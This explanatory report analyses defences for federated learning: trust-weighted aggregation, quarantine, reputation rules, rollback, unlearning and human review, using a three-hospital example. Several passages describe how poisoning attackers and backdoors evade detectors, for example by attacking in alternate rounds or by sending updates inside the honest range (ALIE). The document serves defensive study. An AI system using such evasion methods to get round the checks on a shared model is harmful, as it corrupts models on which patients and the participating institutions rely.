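In round 4, Carrow's trust is 0.7 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.51. In round 6, it is 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.51.

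To set the weights, GAFL first gives each client a raw score:

raw score = eligibility × share of the data × (0.05 + 0.95 × trust)

Eligibility is 0 for a client in quarantine and 1 for all others. A client's share is its fraction of the eligible clients' data. The full formula can also raise the data and trust terms to chosen powers, but the tests set both powers to 1. Each client's weight is its raw score divided by the sum of all clients' raw scores.

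In round 6, Carrow's raw score is 0.1 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.51) = 0.053. Ashby and Brook, which have the same trust, have a combined raw score of 0.737. Carrow's weight is 0.053 / 0.790 = 0.067, about two-thirds of its normal weight. If the hospitals propose 0.60, 0.40 and 1.00 as before, the new shared value is 0.56. It would be 0.58 with Carrow at full weight and 0.53 with Carrow in quarantine.

The anomaly score has little effect on trust. If Carrow sends a very unusual update with A = 0.98 and its other scores stay the same, Q falls only from 0.85 to 0.73. A new client's trust would even rise, from 0.50 to 0.57. The fall would be larger if an anomaly also lowered the compliance score, but Janardhan and colleagues give no formula for that score. The malicious clients in their tests ended with a mean trust of 0.35, which is consistent with a compliance score near zero.

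### What the GAFL tests found

The team simulated ten clients training a logistic regression, a simple model that computes a probability from a weighted sum of its inputs, on the Adult Income dataset. They treated sex as the protected characteristic and ran 25 rounds, each with all ten clients. They repeated every test with five random seeds.

In most attack scenarios, two clients misbehaved and eight were honest. Malicious clients reversed their updates and multiplied them by three. Non-compliant clients changed the policy version in a signed bundle, which also invalidated the signature. Falsifying clients added 0.25 to their reported scores, up to a maximum of 1. A mixed scenario had one client of each kind, a fourth with biased data and six honest ones.

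The table gives the share of misbehaving clients that each method down-weighted or quarantined in the final round.

| Method | Malicious | Non-compliant | Falsified evidence | Mixed | Processing time per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3.82 ms |
| Averaging with an anomaly filter | 100% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 4.05 ms |
| GAFL without the verifier | 100% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 4.45 ms |
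| Full GAFL | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 173.67 ms |

Only full GAFL caught the falsified evidence, and it quarantined the falsifying clients in all 250 cases (two clients, 25 rounds and five seeds). Without the verifier, clients probably benefited from falsifying, because an honest client reported a true fairness score that was usually too low for the policy, while a falsifying client reported a better one and avoided any penalty.

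These lies were easy to detect. The honest model's fairness score was about 0.82, so adding 0.25 raised the reported score to the maximum of 1. The difference of about 0.18 is more than seven times the tolerance. A lie of 0.02 would pass but wouldn't benefit the client, because full GAFL uses the verifier's figures.

Recalculating fairness and explanations accounted for 97.9% of full GAFL's processing time. An extra 170 milliseconds per round hardly matters, but the delay would be longer for an X-ray model, partly because the explanation method has a quick exact formula only for linear models like the one tested.

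GAFL reduced the malicious clients' mean weight from 0.1000 to 0.0037, probably almost entirely through quarantine. A client with a weight of 0.0925 in the first round and zero in the other 24 would have exactly this mean, and the rules would produce that pattern because a second consecutive anomaly triggers quarantine. With trust scores alone, the formula would still give each malicious client a weight of about 0.056, based on the reported final scores of 0.74 for honest clients and 0.35 for malicious ones.

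Removing the attackers didn't make the model more accurate. Accuracy was 84.04% with GAFL and 84.07% with plain averaging, a difference well within the variation between runs. Simple arithmetic suggests why plain averaging survived. If all ten clients would honestly have proposed the same change, the average with two attackers is

(8 × 1 + 2 × (−3)) / 10 = 0.2

of that change. The model still moves in the right direction, at a fifth of the speed, and a simple model may have time to catch up within 25 rounds. With three attackers, the average would be −0.2 and training would go backwards. The experiment therefore shows that GAFL can find and exclude this kind of attacker, but the attack was too weak to show whether excluding it protects the model.

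### Why GAFL penalised honest clients

When all ten clients were honest and had similar data, GAFL down-weighted or quarantined them in 1,247 of 1,250 cases (99.76%). The fairness threshold was the main cause. The policy allowed a demographic-parity difference of 0.10, but a model trained on this dataset by honest clients had a difference of 0.175. Almost every honest update broke the rule because the data contain a large income gap between men and women, and nothing in the training corrected for it. Raising the threshold to 0.15, which is still below 0.175, reduced the rate only to 98.80%.

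This also makes the 100% rates in the comparison less convincing, because a system that penalised every client would catch every attacker. The number of quarantines for falsified evidence is more convincing, because a high demographic-parity difference leads only to down-weighting.

Down-weighting every client has little effect on the model because the weights must add up to one. If GAFL halved the raw scores of Ashby, Brook and Carrow, their weights would still be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. GAFL's formula also has no separate term for a down-weighting decision. A client loses weight only if its trust falls relative to the others'.

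The rule barely improved fairness either. In one scenario, the team removed 94 of the 117 high-earning women from each of two clients' data. GAFL cut these clients' mean weight by 14.1%, but the final model's demographic-parity difference was 0.181, compared with 0.186 under plain averaging. Janardhan and colleagues suggest combining GAFL with training methods that reduce the disparity directly. A consortium could also measure the disparity of an ordinary, honestly trained model before setting a limit.

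GAFL also quarantined honest clients with heterogeneous data. In the final round, the five runs produced 50 observations of such clients. GAFL quarantined the client in 15 of these, down-weighted it for fairness in 26, and applied no penalty in 9. Across all rounds, the intervention rate for these clients was 76.32%, lower than for clients with homogeneous data, probably because some of the more varied local models happened to meet the fairness limit.

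Persistent anomalies caused 4 of the 15 quarantines. Evidence mismatches caused the other 11, although none of these clients had lied. If a client calculates fairness on its own records and the verifier uses a different set of people, their scores can differ by more than 0.0241 even when both are correct. Carrow might correctly report 0.90 for its own patients, while the university gets 0.86 on its validation set and treats the report as false. Because GAFL recalculates both scores anyway, a consortium could stop asking clients to report them. This would have prevented those 11 quarantines, but the consortium would lose a test of honesty.

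### What GAFL takes on trust

GAFL assumes that the verifier, the programs that make decisions and combine updates, the policy files, the validation data and the log are all trustworthy. A university employee who altered the validation data could get an honest hospital quarantined, even if every signature was valid. Janardhan and colleagues also say that GAFL does not handle unrepresentative validation data or strong collusion between clients. Their own validation data came from the same dataset as the clients' data. The pneumonia consortium would first have to find X-rays that represent both Carrow's patients and Ashby's.

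The verifier has to see each client's model, so GAFL can't run on top of secure aggregation. *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) describes a reputation rule that needs only the result of each round. If the shared model gets noticeably worse, every client that took part loses reputation, and if the round goes well, they all regain some. Honest clients temporarily lose reputation when they share a round with an attacker, but over many rounds with different groups, the attacker should lose the most. This can't work for three hospitals that take part in every round, because their scores would always rise and fall together.

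The GAFL tests didn't include Krum, the trimmed mean or FLTrust. Janardhan and colleagues leave those comparisons to future work, so it is unclear whether a median would have handled the reversed updates equally well. A median needs no validation data or evidence from clients, but it couldn't have detected a false report or an outdated policy version.

### Attackers who adapt to the score

The malicious clients in the GAFL tests attacked every round. An attacker who knew the rules could attack only every other round. The client's anomaly score would then never reach the threshold twice in a row, so GAFL would only down-weight the client, and the trust formula would leave it much of its influence.

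*FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025), which is unrelated to NVIDIA's software of the same name, describes a reputation system designed to counter such attackers. Every client starts with a reputation of 0.5, which rises by 0.05 after a good round and falls by 0.15 after a suspicious one. The system compares each client's reputation with a threshold that changes during training. Clients above the threshold take part fully, those between the threshold and half its value have reduced influence, and those below half are excluded until their reputation recovers.

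The team tested attackers that behaved well 70% of the time. Over ten rounds, such a client would gain 7 × 0.05 = 0.35 and lose 3 × 0.15 = 0.45, so its reputation would slowly fall. But an attacker that struck in only two rounds out of ten would gain 0.40 and lose 0.30, so its reputation would rise even if the system recognised every attack. The team didn't test this pattern, which an attacker who knew the two rates could work out. The printed algorithm also recalculates a client's score from its recent updates whenever the client takes part, so the fixed gains and losses may have less effect than calculated here.

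Younesi and colleagues also tested attackers that imitate honest updates. In ALIE ("a little is enough"), the attackers estimate the average and spread of the honest updates, then all send values slightly off the average in the same direction. If honest values for a parameter range from 0.40 to 0.60, five attackers that each send 0.42 stay within the honest range but together lower the average.

The tests used 100 clients, about 20 of them malicious, and three sets of images. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

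| Attack | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Photographs of objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.958 | 0.895 | 0.855 |
| Alternating good and bad rounds | 0.916 | 0.889 | 0.787 |
| ALIE | 0.863 | 0.226 | 0.293 |

These scores probably show how well the model classified images, although the paper presents them as a measure of how well the system detects malicious clients. They are high even without an attack, when there are no malicious clients to detect, and the ALIE scores reappear in a later table as the model's accuracy. On either reading, the defence coped with the alternating attackers but failed against ALIE on two of the three datasets. On the photographs, the model's loss under ALIE was 3.85, which is worse than the 2.30 it would have had by giving all ten categories equal probability.

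A longer memory makes it harder for an attacker to recover its reputation through a few good rounds. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation* (2026) keeps 90% of the old score in each round, compared with GAFL's 70%. If an attacker's score has fallen to 0.3 and each good round counts as 1, it would need six good rounds to get above 0.6 with the longer memory and two with GAFL's. In the paper's test, attackers that briefly behaved well regained some reputation, but not enough to return to full weight. However, the system took 15 to 20 rounds to identify them, and a longer memory also slows identification.

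*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu, 2026) describes a system that uses a separate short-term memory for suspected clients. The system flags a client whose reported loss stops changing or jumps abruptly, then keeps that client's influence low for some time, even if the next few rounds look normal. The client can later regain trust if it is stable. Because the system never excludes a client completely, this is temporary down-weighting rather than quarantine.

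A client's history doesn't help if the system never detects its attacks. Bouchiha and Blanc (2026), in *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning*, warn that attackers who get past a filter can build up reputation and gain influence over later training, especially if the system calculates reputation separately from the filter that accepts or rejects updates. They link the two, so that a client's reputation largely reflects how often the filter accepts its updates, and a client whose updates keep being rejected loses influence. But the link also carries the filter's mistakes into the reputation scores. If the filter accepts a careful attacker's updates in 95 rounds out of 100, the attacker will have an excellent reputation, while an honest hospital whose updates are often rejected will have a poor one.

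## When quarantine hits an honest client, and how the model is repaired

A hospital that treats a rare disease sends updates unlike anyone else's, and an attacker who imitates such a hospital can send exactly the same ones. If the coordinator has only the updates, it has to quarantine both or accept both. Better thresholds can reduce mistakes but can't eliminate them.

Some training methods make the problem worse. q-fair learning gives more influence to clients on which the model does badly. Each client multiplies its update by F^q, where F is its loss and q sets the strength of the correction. With q = 1, a clinic with a loss of 2 sends an update four times as large as it would with a loss of 0.5, so size alone can't separate an honest clinic with a high loss from an attacker. *FUSE* (2026) describes a defence for this kind of training that also uses a small set of trusted, labelled data.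 The defence still rejected up to 9.7% of the honest high-loss updates that fair training is supposed to protect, depending on the benchmark.

Other attacks, like ALIE, stay within the honest range. *Fairis* (2026) discusses some that make a model less fair while barely changing its accuracy.

### A limit on every rule

Suppose the university knows that either Brook or Carrow is a saboteur, but not which. Ashby proposed a value of 0.60, Brook 0.40 and Carrow 1.00. The hospitals have equal weight, and each one's loss is the squared distance between the shared value and the value it proposed. The best value for the two honest hospitals is 0.80 if Brook is the saboteur and 0.50 if Carrow is, but the university receives the same three numbers in both cases, so they can't tell it which case it is in. If it chooses 0.65, it is 0.15 away from the best value either way, which adds 0.15² = 0.0225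 to the honest hospitals' average loss. Any other choice would add more than that in one of the two cases.

Quarantining Carrow means choosing 0.50, so the extra loss is zero if Carrow is the saboteur and 0.09 if Brook is. With these numbers, quarantine has a lower average loss than the compromise only if the university is more than 75% sure that Carrow is the saboteur.

*Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) proves a general lower bound with the same kind of argument. It compares two scenarios that differ only in which clients are honest and shows that every possible model does badly in at least one of them.

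They measure differences between clients through gradients. A client's gradient shows in which direction its loss rises fastest, and how steeply. Their assumption is

average of ‖gᵢ − g‖² over the honest clients ≤ G² + B²‖g‖²

where gᵢ is client i's gradient, g is the honest clients' average gradient and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. G limits the disagreement that remains at the best shared model, where g is zero. B limits how fast the disagreement can grow away from that model. An algorithm can guarantee an extra loss of at most ε only if

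f/n < 1/(2 + B²)

ε ≥ (1/(8μ)) × f/(n − (2 + B²)f) × G²

Here n is the number of clients and f is the number of malicious ones. The extra loss is the honest clients' average loss under the final model minus the lowest average loss any model could give them. The constant μ is the minimum curvature of the honest clients' average loss, so a larger μ means the loss rises more steeply around the best model.

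In the example, f = 1, n = 3, μ = 2 and B = 0. With G² = 0.36, which is large enough whichever two hospitals are honest, the bound is 0.0225, the same as before. If B were 1 or more, no guarantee would be possible with one saboteur among three hospitals.

The bound covers quarantine because it applies to the final model, however the coordinator produced it. But it doesn't show how many honest clients a rule must flag. A coordinator that never quarantined anyone would have no false alarms, and the bound would still apply to its model. The bound also describes the worst case, so a clumsy attacker may be easy to catch. Most importantly for the consortium, the theorem assumes that the algorithm has no outside information about which clients are honest. An inspector who looks at Carrow's X-rays adds such information, and may be able to settle a case that no calculation on the updates could.

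The formula for ε applies to losses with a single lowest point. Neural network losses generally don't have one, but Allouah and colleagues derive a similar bound for other losses. They also tested a simple classifier with ten honest clients, each holding images of only one digit, and one to nine attackers that reversed their updates. Four robust aggregation methods, including Krum and the median, all failed once attackers made up more than a quarter of the clients.

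### How often a flag is right

Whether the university can be 75% sure depends partly on how rare attackers are. In an invented federation of 1,000 clients, 20 are malicious, and the detector flags all 20 along with 9.68% of the honest clients. GAFL's anomaly score flagged malicious and honest heterogeneous updates at these rates in a simulation with ten clients, so they are only illustrative here.

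| | Clients | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 20 | 20 |
| Honest | 980 | 95 |
| Total | 1,000 | 115 |

The detector catches every malicious client, but only 20 of its 115 flags, or about 17%, are correct. A flagged client is therefore almost five times as likely to be honest as malicious. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 2%.

Waiting for another flag helps only if honest clients get flagged by chance. If flags were independent across rounds, 92% of honest clients would get at least one within 25 rounds, but fewer than 1% would get flagged in both of any two given consecutive rounds. But an honest chest clinic gets flagged because its patients are unusual, and they will be just as unusual in the next round. In GAFL's tests, honest clients were quarantined for persistent anomalies in 4 of 50 final-round observations, whereas independent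 flags would have produced about 0.5. The sample is small, but it suggests that a repeated flag may show only that a client is consistently different.

### Suspending first or hearing first

The case for suspending a flagged client immediately has three premises. A harmful update enters the model at the next aggregation, so a review that takes days comes too late. Repairing the model afterwards takes a lot of work and may fail. A mistaken suspension does little lasting harm, because an honest client can return.

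One argument for giving a client notice and a hearing before suspending it is that only a small share of flags are correct. Another is that the client knows things the coordinator doesn't, such as how its staff label X-rays, so asking is the quickest way to find a mistake. A third is that a mistaken suspension does harm. While Carrow is away, the model trains without its patients' data, and other hospitals may start to treat Carrow as a suspect. *Fairness in Federated Learning* warns that defences can misclassify underrepresented clients as adversaries, and criticises research that equates protecting the system with protecting its users.

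Much of the disagreement is about the relative size of two harms. Let H be the harm that a malicious client would do during the review, and C the harm of excluding an honest client for the same period. In the invented federation, suspending every flagged client prevents 20H of harm and causes 95C, so it is worthwhile only if H is more than 4.75 times C. A backdoor in a diagnostic model could easily exceed that threshold, but a slight loss of accuracy that later rounds would correct probably wouldn't.

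Suppose Brook's new X-ray machine saves images with black and white reversed. Brook is honest, but its updates harm the model, and holding a hearing before suspending it would let in several more days of them. Immediate suspension is therefore right, even though nobody has done anything wrong. But only Brook can find the fault, so if the suspension came without an explanation, the machine would stay unfixed.

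Acting quickly is less urgent when an attack is slow. If someone at Carrow has shifted the model slightly in every round for three months, three more days make little difference. Giving Carrow notice is risky, though, because the attacker could restore the original labels before anyone looked. The university should save Carrow's past updates and arrange an inspection before it explains its suspicions in detail.

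In the third case, a rival gains from an exclusion. *Fairness in Federated Learning* notes that institutions in a federation often compete in the same market. Brook might not need to accuse Carrow, because in the GAFL example a change in Brook's own update was enough to get Carrow flagged. If the flag led to an automatic suspension, Brook would have removed a competitor without breaking a rule, and a hearing would protect Carrow only if Brook had no vote in it.

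In urgent cases, the consortium could suspend a client briefly without finding it at fault, notify it the same day, and hold a hearing soon afterwards. If the possible damage is small or slow, the consortium can let the client keep contributing at reduced weight until the hearing.

### Terms for suspension and return

Carrow can't respond meaningfully to a notice that reads only "anomalous update". In *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, a survey that has not been peer reviewed, Mohammed, Alhadidi and Ngom (2026) argue that a meaningful response to poisoning depends on evidence, verifiable by others, of who acted, what changed and when. Carrow's notice should therefore include the rule and its version, the round, the score, the limit and the digest of the update. Carrow can use the digest to check that the university scored the update Carrow sent. This check matters because a compromised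 server can manipulate aggregation or alter clients' weights, as Mohammed and colleagues point out.

Detailed reasons also help an attacker stay just below the limit next time. Three hospitals that have signed a contract can probably accept that risk. A federation of phones might tell a client only the type of problem, since a banned attacker there can come back under another name.

The suspension also needs an end date. The consortium's rules already require a manual review after three rounds, but a review with no deadline could keep Carrow out indefinitely. Suppose the limit is five working days, after which Carrow returns at reduced weight unless the reviewer records new evidence. At one round an hour, a study of 100 rounds would finish in just over four days, so training could end before Carrow is cleared. The agreement should require the university either to pause training during the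 review or to run extra rounds that include Carrow if it is cleared.

An appeal should go to someone who didn't make the original decision and doesn't work for the coordinator or a competing hospital. That person needs evidence the detector didn't have, such as a sample of X-rays with their labels, because recalculating the same score would only give the same answer.

The conditions for a client's return should match the cause of its quarantine. Brook can return once a test batch from the repaired machine looks normal. If Carrow is an honest clinic with unusual patients, it has nothing to fix, and the unchanged detector would flag it again in the next round. The consortium then has to change the detection rule, for example by comparing Carrow's updates with its own past updates. If doubts remain, Carrow could train for a few rounds at zero weight while the university tests what each update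 would have done to the model.

Automatic systems can restore clients too quickly. *Fast, Private, and Protected* describes a reputation rule that, in its tests, multiplied a client's score by 0.85 after a bad round and by 1.2 after a good one, up to a maximum of 1. Since 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, one good round undoes one bad round. This helps an honest client that shared a round with an attacker, but it also lets an attacker regain its full reputation by behaving well every other round.

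### Going back to a saved model

Quarantine stops Carrow's next update but leaves the earlier ones in the model. In the twelfth round of the original example, the shared value was 0.58 with Carrow and would have been 0.53 without it. The university could subtract the 0.05 immediately. By round 40, subtraction no longer works, because Ashby and Brook have trained 28 times on models affected by Carrow's change, and this has changed their own updates.

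In the *Fast, Private, and Protected* experiments, the model sometimes failed to regain its accuracy after a severe attack, even after several rounds without one. The system therefore uses rollback. In each round, clients report the current model's loss on their own data. If the average is more than 1.25 times that of the last approved model, the server discards the current model and restores the approved one. When one of 12 clients sent random noise, this method and the trimmed mean both reached about 80% accuracy, while the median reached about 60% and the attack completely disrupted plain averaging.

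The rule catches sudden damage but can miss gradual damage. If an attack raised the loss by 20% in each round, every model would pass, and after four rounds the loss would have doubled. A backdoor might not raise the loss at all. The rule also relies on losses that the clients report themselves. In the tests, nine clients evaluated each model, so if eight honestly reported a loss of 1, the ninth could force a rollback by claiming 3.3.

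After an investigation, the university can choose the restore point by hand. If Carrow's machine became infected in round 40 and the university noticed in round 100, it can restore the model from round 39 and repeat rounds 40 to 100 without Carrow. This requires a saved copy of the model from round 39 and a reliable date for the infection. If Carrow was malicious from the start, the only safe restore point is the untrained model.

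### Retraining and federated unlearning

Retraining from scratch without the client removes its influence completely, but the other clients have to be available again. Federated unlearning is meant to produce a similar model with less work, usually by adjusting the existing model or using stored updates to shorten retraining.

*Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a method called FAUN on handwritten digits, with 20 clients, six of them malicious. FAUN averages each malicious client's last ten updates and adjusts the result to harm the model's performance on a small clean dataset as much as possible. It then subtracts this harmful change from the model. FAUN did this during the first ten rounds of repair while the honest clients kept training, and they then continued alone for 40 more rounds.

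The table shows accuracy after an attack that aimed to lower it, and the success rate of a separate backdoor attack. The times are for the attack on accuracy.

| Repair | Accuracy | Backdoor success | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4% | 99.8% | – |
| Retraining | 97.8% | 0.3% | 406 seconds |
| FAUN | 96.3% | 0.5% | 124 seconds |
| Crab | 93.6% | 0.8% | 376 seconds |
| FedEraser | 95.3% | 1.1% | 490 seconds |
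| FedRecover | 92.7% | 0.5% | 790 seconds |

FedEraser and FedRecover were slower than retraining and produced worse models, so there was no reason to use them here. FAUN did well, but Zhao and colleagues assumed that the server had correctly identified all six attackers. If one of the six had been an honest chest clinic, FAUN would have pushed the model away from what it had learned from the clinic.

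Results on harder tasks vary much more. *Not All Retained Clients Are Equal* (Nguyen and Pham, 2026) compares retraining with eight unlearning methods in a simulation of 64 clients, one of which had false labels. The paper's own method, PDF, retrains for 20 rounds with only 25 of the remaining clients. It gives priority to clients whose past updates agreed with the shared model and didn't resemble those of the removed client. The table gives accuracy on the remaining clients' data for some of the methods. The task was to sort photographs into ten categories, so guessing would score about 10%.

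| Repair | Accuracy, very different data | Accuracy, moderately different data | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 55.3% | 86.9% | 845 GB |
| PDF (balanced setting) | 54.5% | 82.8% | 259 GB |
| FOUL | 52.1% | 82.7% | 329 GB |
| FedRecovery | 37.1% | 46.8% | 215 GB |
| CONDA | 14.7% | 9.0% | 215 GB |
| FedEraser | 9.7% | 24.7% | 236 GB |

Several methods that need little computation left the model only guessing. It predicted the removed client's labels badly, but any model that guesses would, so this is not good evidence that it forgot the client. FedEraser's results depended heavily on the setting. It came within 2.5 percentage points of retraining in Zhao and colleagues' test. In this one, it did no better than guessing on the very different data and was 62 points below retraining on the moderately different data. Both teams were comparing FedEraser with their own method, so neither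 had much reason to tune it carefully.

The 845 GB used for retraining also looks higher than necessary. It is 63/16 times the 215 GB used by the methods that needed the least, and the same ratio holds for the study's other two datasets. This suggests that all 63 remaining clients took part in every round of retraining, whereas the original training used 16 per round. Retraining with 16 per round would have needed only about 215 GB. PDF's repair stage seems to have needed about 45 GB, which is still less, but by a smaller margin.

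If the consortium removed Carrow, PDF would tend to leave out other chest clinics too, because their updates resemble Carrow's. There is a technical reason to prefer dissimilar clients, since Nguyen and Pham found that choosing the most similar ones instead lowered accuracy from 54.5% to 37.7% on the very different data. But patients of the other chest clinics could lose out twice, first when Carrow's contribution is removed and again when their own clinics are left out.

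A repair can also leave a backdoor in place while the model appears healthy. In *Causal Unlearning in Collaborative Optimization*, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) estimated one client's influence mathematically and subtracted it. In their backdoor test, one of ten clients was malicious.

| Repair | Accuracy on normal images | Backdoor success | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.65% | 84.35% | – |
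| Fast unlearning | 72.61% | 71.37% | 4.34 seconds |
| Retraining | 72.58% | 9.64% | 1,867.89 seconds |

Mahdavi and colleagues call the fast method a first-line defence, with retraining to follow. The defence is weak, since the backdoor still worked more than two-thirds of the time. Accuracy on normal images doesn't reveal this. The team could measure the backdoor because they had planted it and knew its trigger, which a hospital consortium usually wouldn't know.

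Many of these methods need a stored history of clients' updates. For three hospitals, 100 rounds and a model with 11 million parameters, the history takes up about 13 GB, which is easy to store. Privacy is the bigger problem. *PDLRecover* (2025) points out that keeping this history exposes the clients' updates to a curious server. A coordinator that uses secure aggregation has no individual updates to store.

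Unlearning also has less of an advantage as the removed share grows. *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (2026) reports that removing eight of ten clients made the repair stage of its method resemble full retraining. Removing Ashby, which holds 60% of the X-rays, might have a similar effect.

For three hospitals, retraining is often the better choice. A hundred rounds of an hour each take just over four days, and the hospitals don't need to find the backdoor's trigger or trust an approximation. But they must first have identified the right hospital to exclude. Carrow might be honest, with pneumonia in half of its 1,000 X-rays, compared with one in twenty of Ashby's 6,000. Retraining without Carrow would then remove 500 pneumonia cases and leave Ashby's 300 and whatever Brook has.

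## Which decisions a person must review, and what review achieves

The consortium can't tell from Carrow's updates whether to retrain without Carrow, so someone has to look at its X-rays and decide. Manual review makes an action wait until a named person has examined it. A consortium can require review at four points between writing the training code and treating a patient.

| What the person reviews | Likely reviewer | Action that waits | Who is affected by a mistake |
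|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | Staff at each hospital | Running the code on patient records | Everyone whose records the code can read |
| A flagged hospital or round | A data manager or independent inspector | A long quarantine, expulsion or return | One hospital, and everyone who uses the model |
| A finished model | A committee of the members | Releasing the model | Every patient whose X-ray the model assesses |
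| A single output | A radiologist | Treating the patient or sending them home | One patient |

Reviews of code, hospitals and finished models are rare enough that people can spend hours or days on each. But a busy hospital may produce hundreds of outputs a day, so it has to choose which ones to review, and its radiologists may have only a minute or two for each.

### Code before it runs on patient records

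Federated learning keeps patient records inside a hospital only if the training code does what its author claims. A malicious program could copy records into the update it sends back.

Data owners at three Dutch population studies, in Rotterdam, Maastricht and Leiden, reviewed code in this way before their data was used to train and test a model that estimates a person's age from a brain scan. The studies used vantage6, a platform that runs approved programs at each site. According to *MRI-based and metabolomics-based age scores act synergetically for mortality prediction* (2024), the project's developers packaged the training program as a Docker image, a file containing a program and everything it needs to run. Developers at each institution then helped the local data owners examine which datasets the program read and which results it sent to the server. The owners decided whether to add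 it to the list of programs allowed to run on their computer.

The list identifies each program by its digest, so the owners' approval covers only the exact file they examined, and the computer refuses a changed version until they approve it.

However, the digest doesn't cover the settings a researcher sends with each task. Suppose the owners approve a program that reports the average age of any group the researcher names. If the researcher names a group with one member, the program reveals that person's age. Reviewers therefore have to consider what the program could do with the worst possible settings as well as the expected ones.

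The Dutch project also needed more computing power than vantage6's usual setup provided. Each task therefore started a second program, called a wrapper, which downloaded and verified the training program and sent the job to the institution's computing cluster. The protection now also depended on the wrapper's check, so the wrapper needed as careful a review as the training program.

*Multi-center End-to-End Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (Süwer, Klemm and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform for medical research that has hospitals review every training run. The person responsible for a hospital's data receives a request showing the project's settings, the programs it will run and the patient variables it will use. That person can refuse, or agree but leave out particular patients. By default, the researcher can't start until three sites have agreed.

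Reviewing each run deals with the problem of settings but takes more staff time. A hospital that can leave out patients can also change the study. If Carrow left out patients who were difficult to diagnose, its results would look better and the model would learn less about difficult cases. Süwer and colleagues tested FL-Net on public data with all the simulated sites on one server, so their results show that the software works but not how well hospital staff judge requests.

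PySyft lets researchers run code on data they can't see. *Syft 0.5* (2021) describes how the data's owner can review requests manually or set a policy that approves them automatically. Although a policy saves time on routine requests, such as counting the patients in a large group, nobody notices a request that meets its wording but defeats its purpose.

PySyft can also require approval from two parties that are each keeping something secret from the other. In *Double Blind Evals* (2026), a company has a secret model and an outside evaluator has secret test questions. They upload both, along with the code to run them, to an enclave, which is a protected computing environment like those used for attested training. The enclave runs the code only after both parties approve it, and they choose beforehand who receives the result. A hospital consortium could use the same arrangement to have an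 outsider test its model on X-rays that the members never see.

Each party may redact parts of its code before uploading it. The reviewer then approves the program without having read those parts, and has to rely on the enclave's restrictions for them.

### Flagged hospitals and finished models

Someone who reviews a flagged hospital should examine both the hospital's data and the rule that produced the flag. They should look especially closely at the rule if it left no client eligible, which is when GAFL refers a round for review. An attack on the whole federation could leave no client eligible, but a badly chosen rule is often the more likely cause.

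Before a model leaves the consortium, the members must decide whether it is good enough. GovTech recommends separate formal sign-offs for releasing a model and for putting it into production. In the pneumonia study, the consortium could sign off on release when it gives the model to Brook, and Brook could sign off on production when its emergency department starts using the model.

The guide also lists the evidence that people should see. This includes the approved participants, a description of the data, the training configuration, the privacy settings, the security review and the test results. The model should have met agreed standards for performance, fairness, robustness and privacy. Named people should be responsible for monitoring it, and the members should have tested their procedure for restoring an earlier version, or at least scheduled a test. A committee with such a list can refuse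 to sign because an item is missing, without having to argue that the model is dangerous.

A committee can still approve a bad model if the standards are poor. Suppose the consortium allows an error rate of 2% and tests the model on 10,000 X-rays:

| Hospital | X-rays tested | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby | 6,000 | 90 | 1.5% |
| Brook | 3,000 | 60 | 2.0% |
| Carrow | 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% |
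| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 2.0% |

The model passes, although it is wrong for one in twenty of Carrow's patients. A separate limit for each hospital would have stopped the release or restricted it to Ashby and Brook.

Before training in FL-Net, hospitals approve a request that specifies whether the consortium will publish the model or keep it at the participating sites. This prevents a dispute afterwards, but hospitals that agree to publication do so before anyone knows how well the model works or what it reveals about their patients. Letting them decide again after testing would allow them to use that information.

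### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems while they are in use. It therefore doesn't require a person to approve training code or a quarantine.

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the official text as it stood on 27 July 2026. The provider, which develops the system, must supply it in a form that lets the people who oversee it do five things, as far as this is appropriate and proportionate:

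1. Understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults.
2. Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.
3. Interpret the output correctly.
4. Decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output.
5. Intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

The provider can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to implement. In the pneumonia study, the provider might be the university and the deployer might be Brook.

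None of these five points requires a person to approve an output before it is used. A radiologist may have the power to overrule the model and still see only a few of its outputs. Article 14 therefore generally requires that people be able to intervene, and lets providers and deployers decide how often people should review outputs.

Article 14(5) sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces from a camera with a database. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. Both must have the necessary competence, training and authority.

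Under the exception, the two-person requirement doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A police force is therefore not automatically exempt. A wrong identification in these fields can lead to arrest or refusal of entry, so the exception could remove the check where a mistake does the most harm. The exception doesn't require a check by one person instead, but the rest of Article 14 still applies.

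Recital 73 of the Act, an explanatory passage that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows the two people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. How much the second person adds then depends on how independently the two work.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 identifications, of which 20 are wrong. Each verifier spots 70% of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects 2% of the correct ones. With one verifier, six wrong identifications get through. With two who work independently, the number falls to

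20 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 1.8

If the second verifier can see the first one's approval and copies it half the time, 3.9 wrong identifications get through, so the second check loses half its benefit. Two independent verifiers also reject about 39 correct identifications, while one rejects about 20. The extra rejections are acceptable if a rejection means that nobody is arrested, but they might not be if the system is searching for a missing child.

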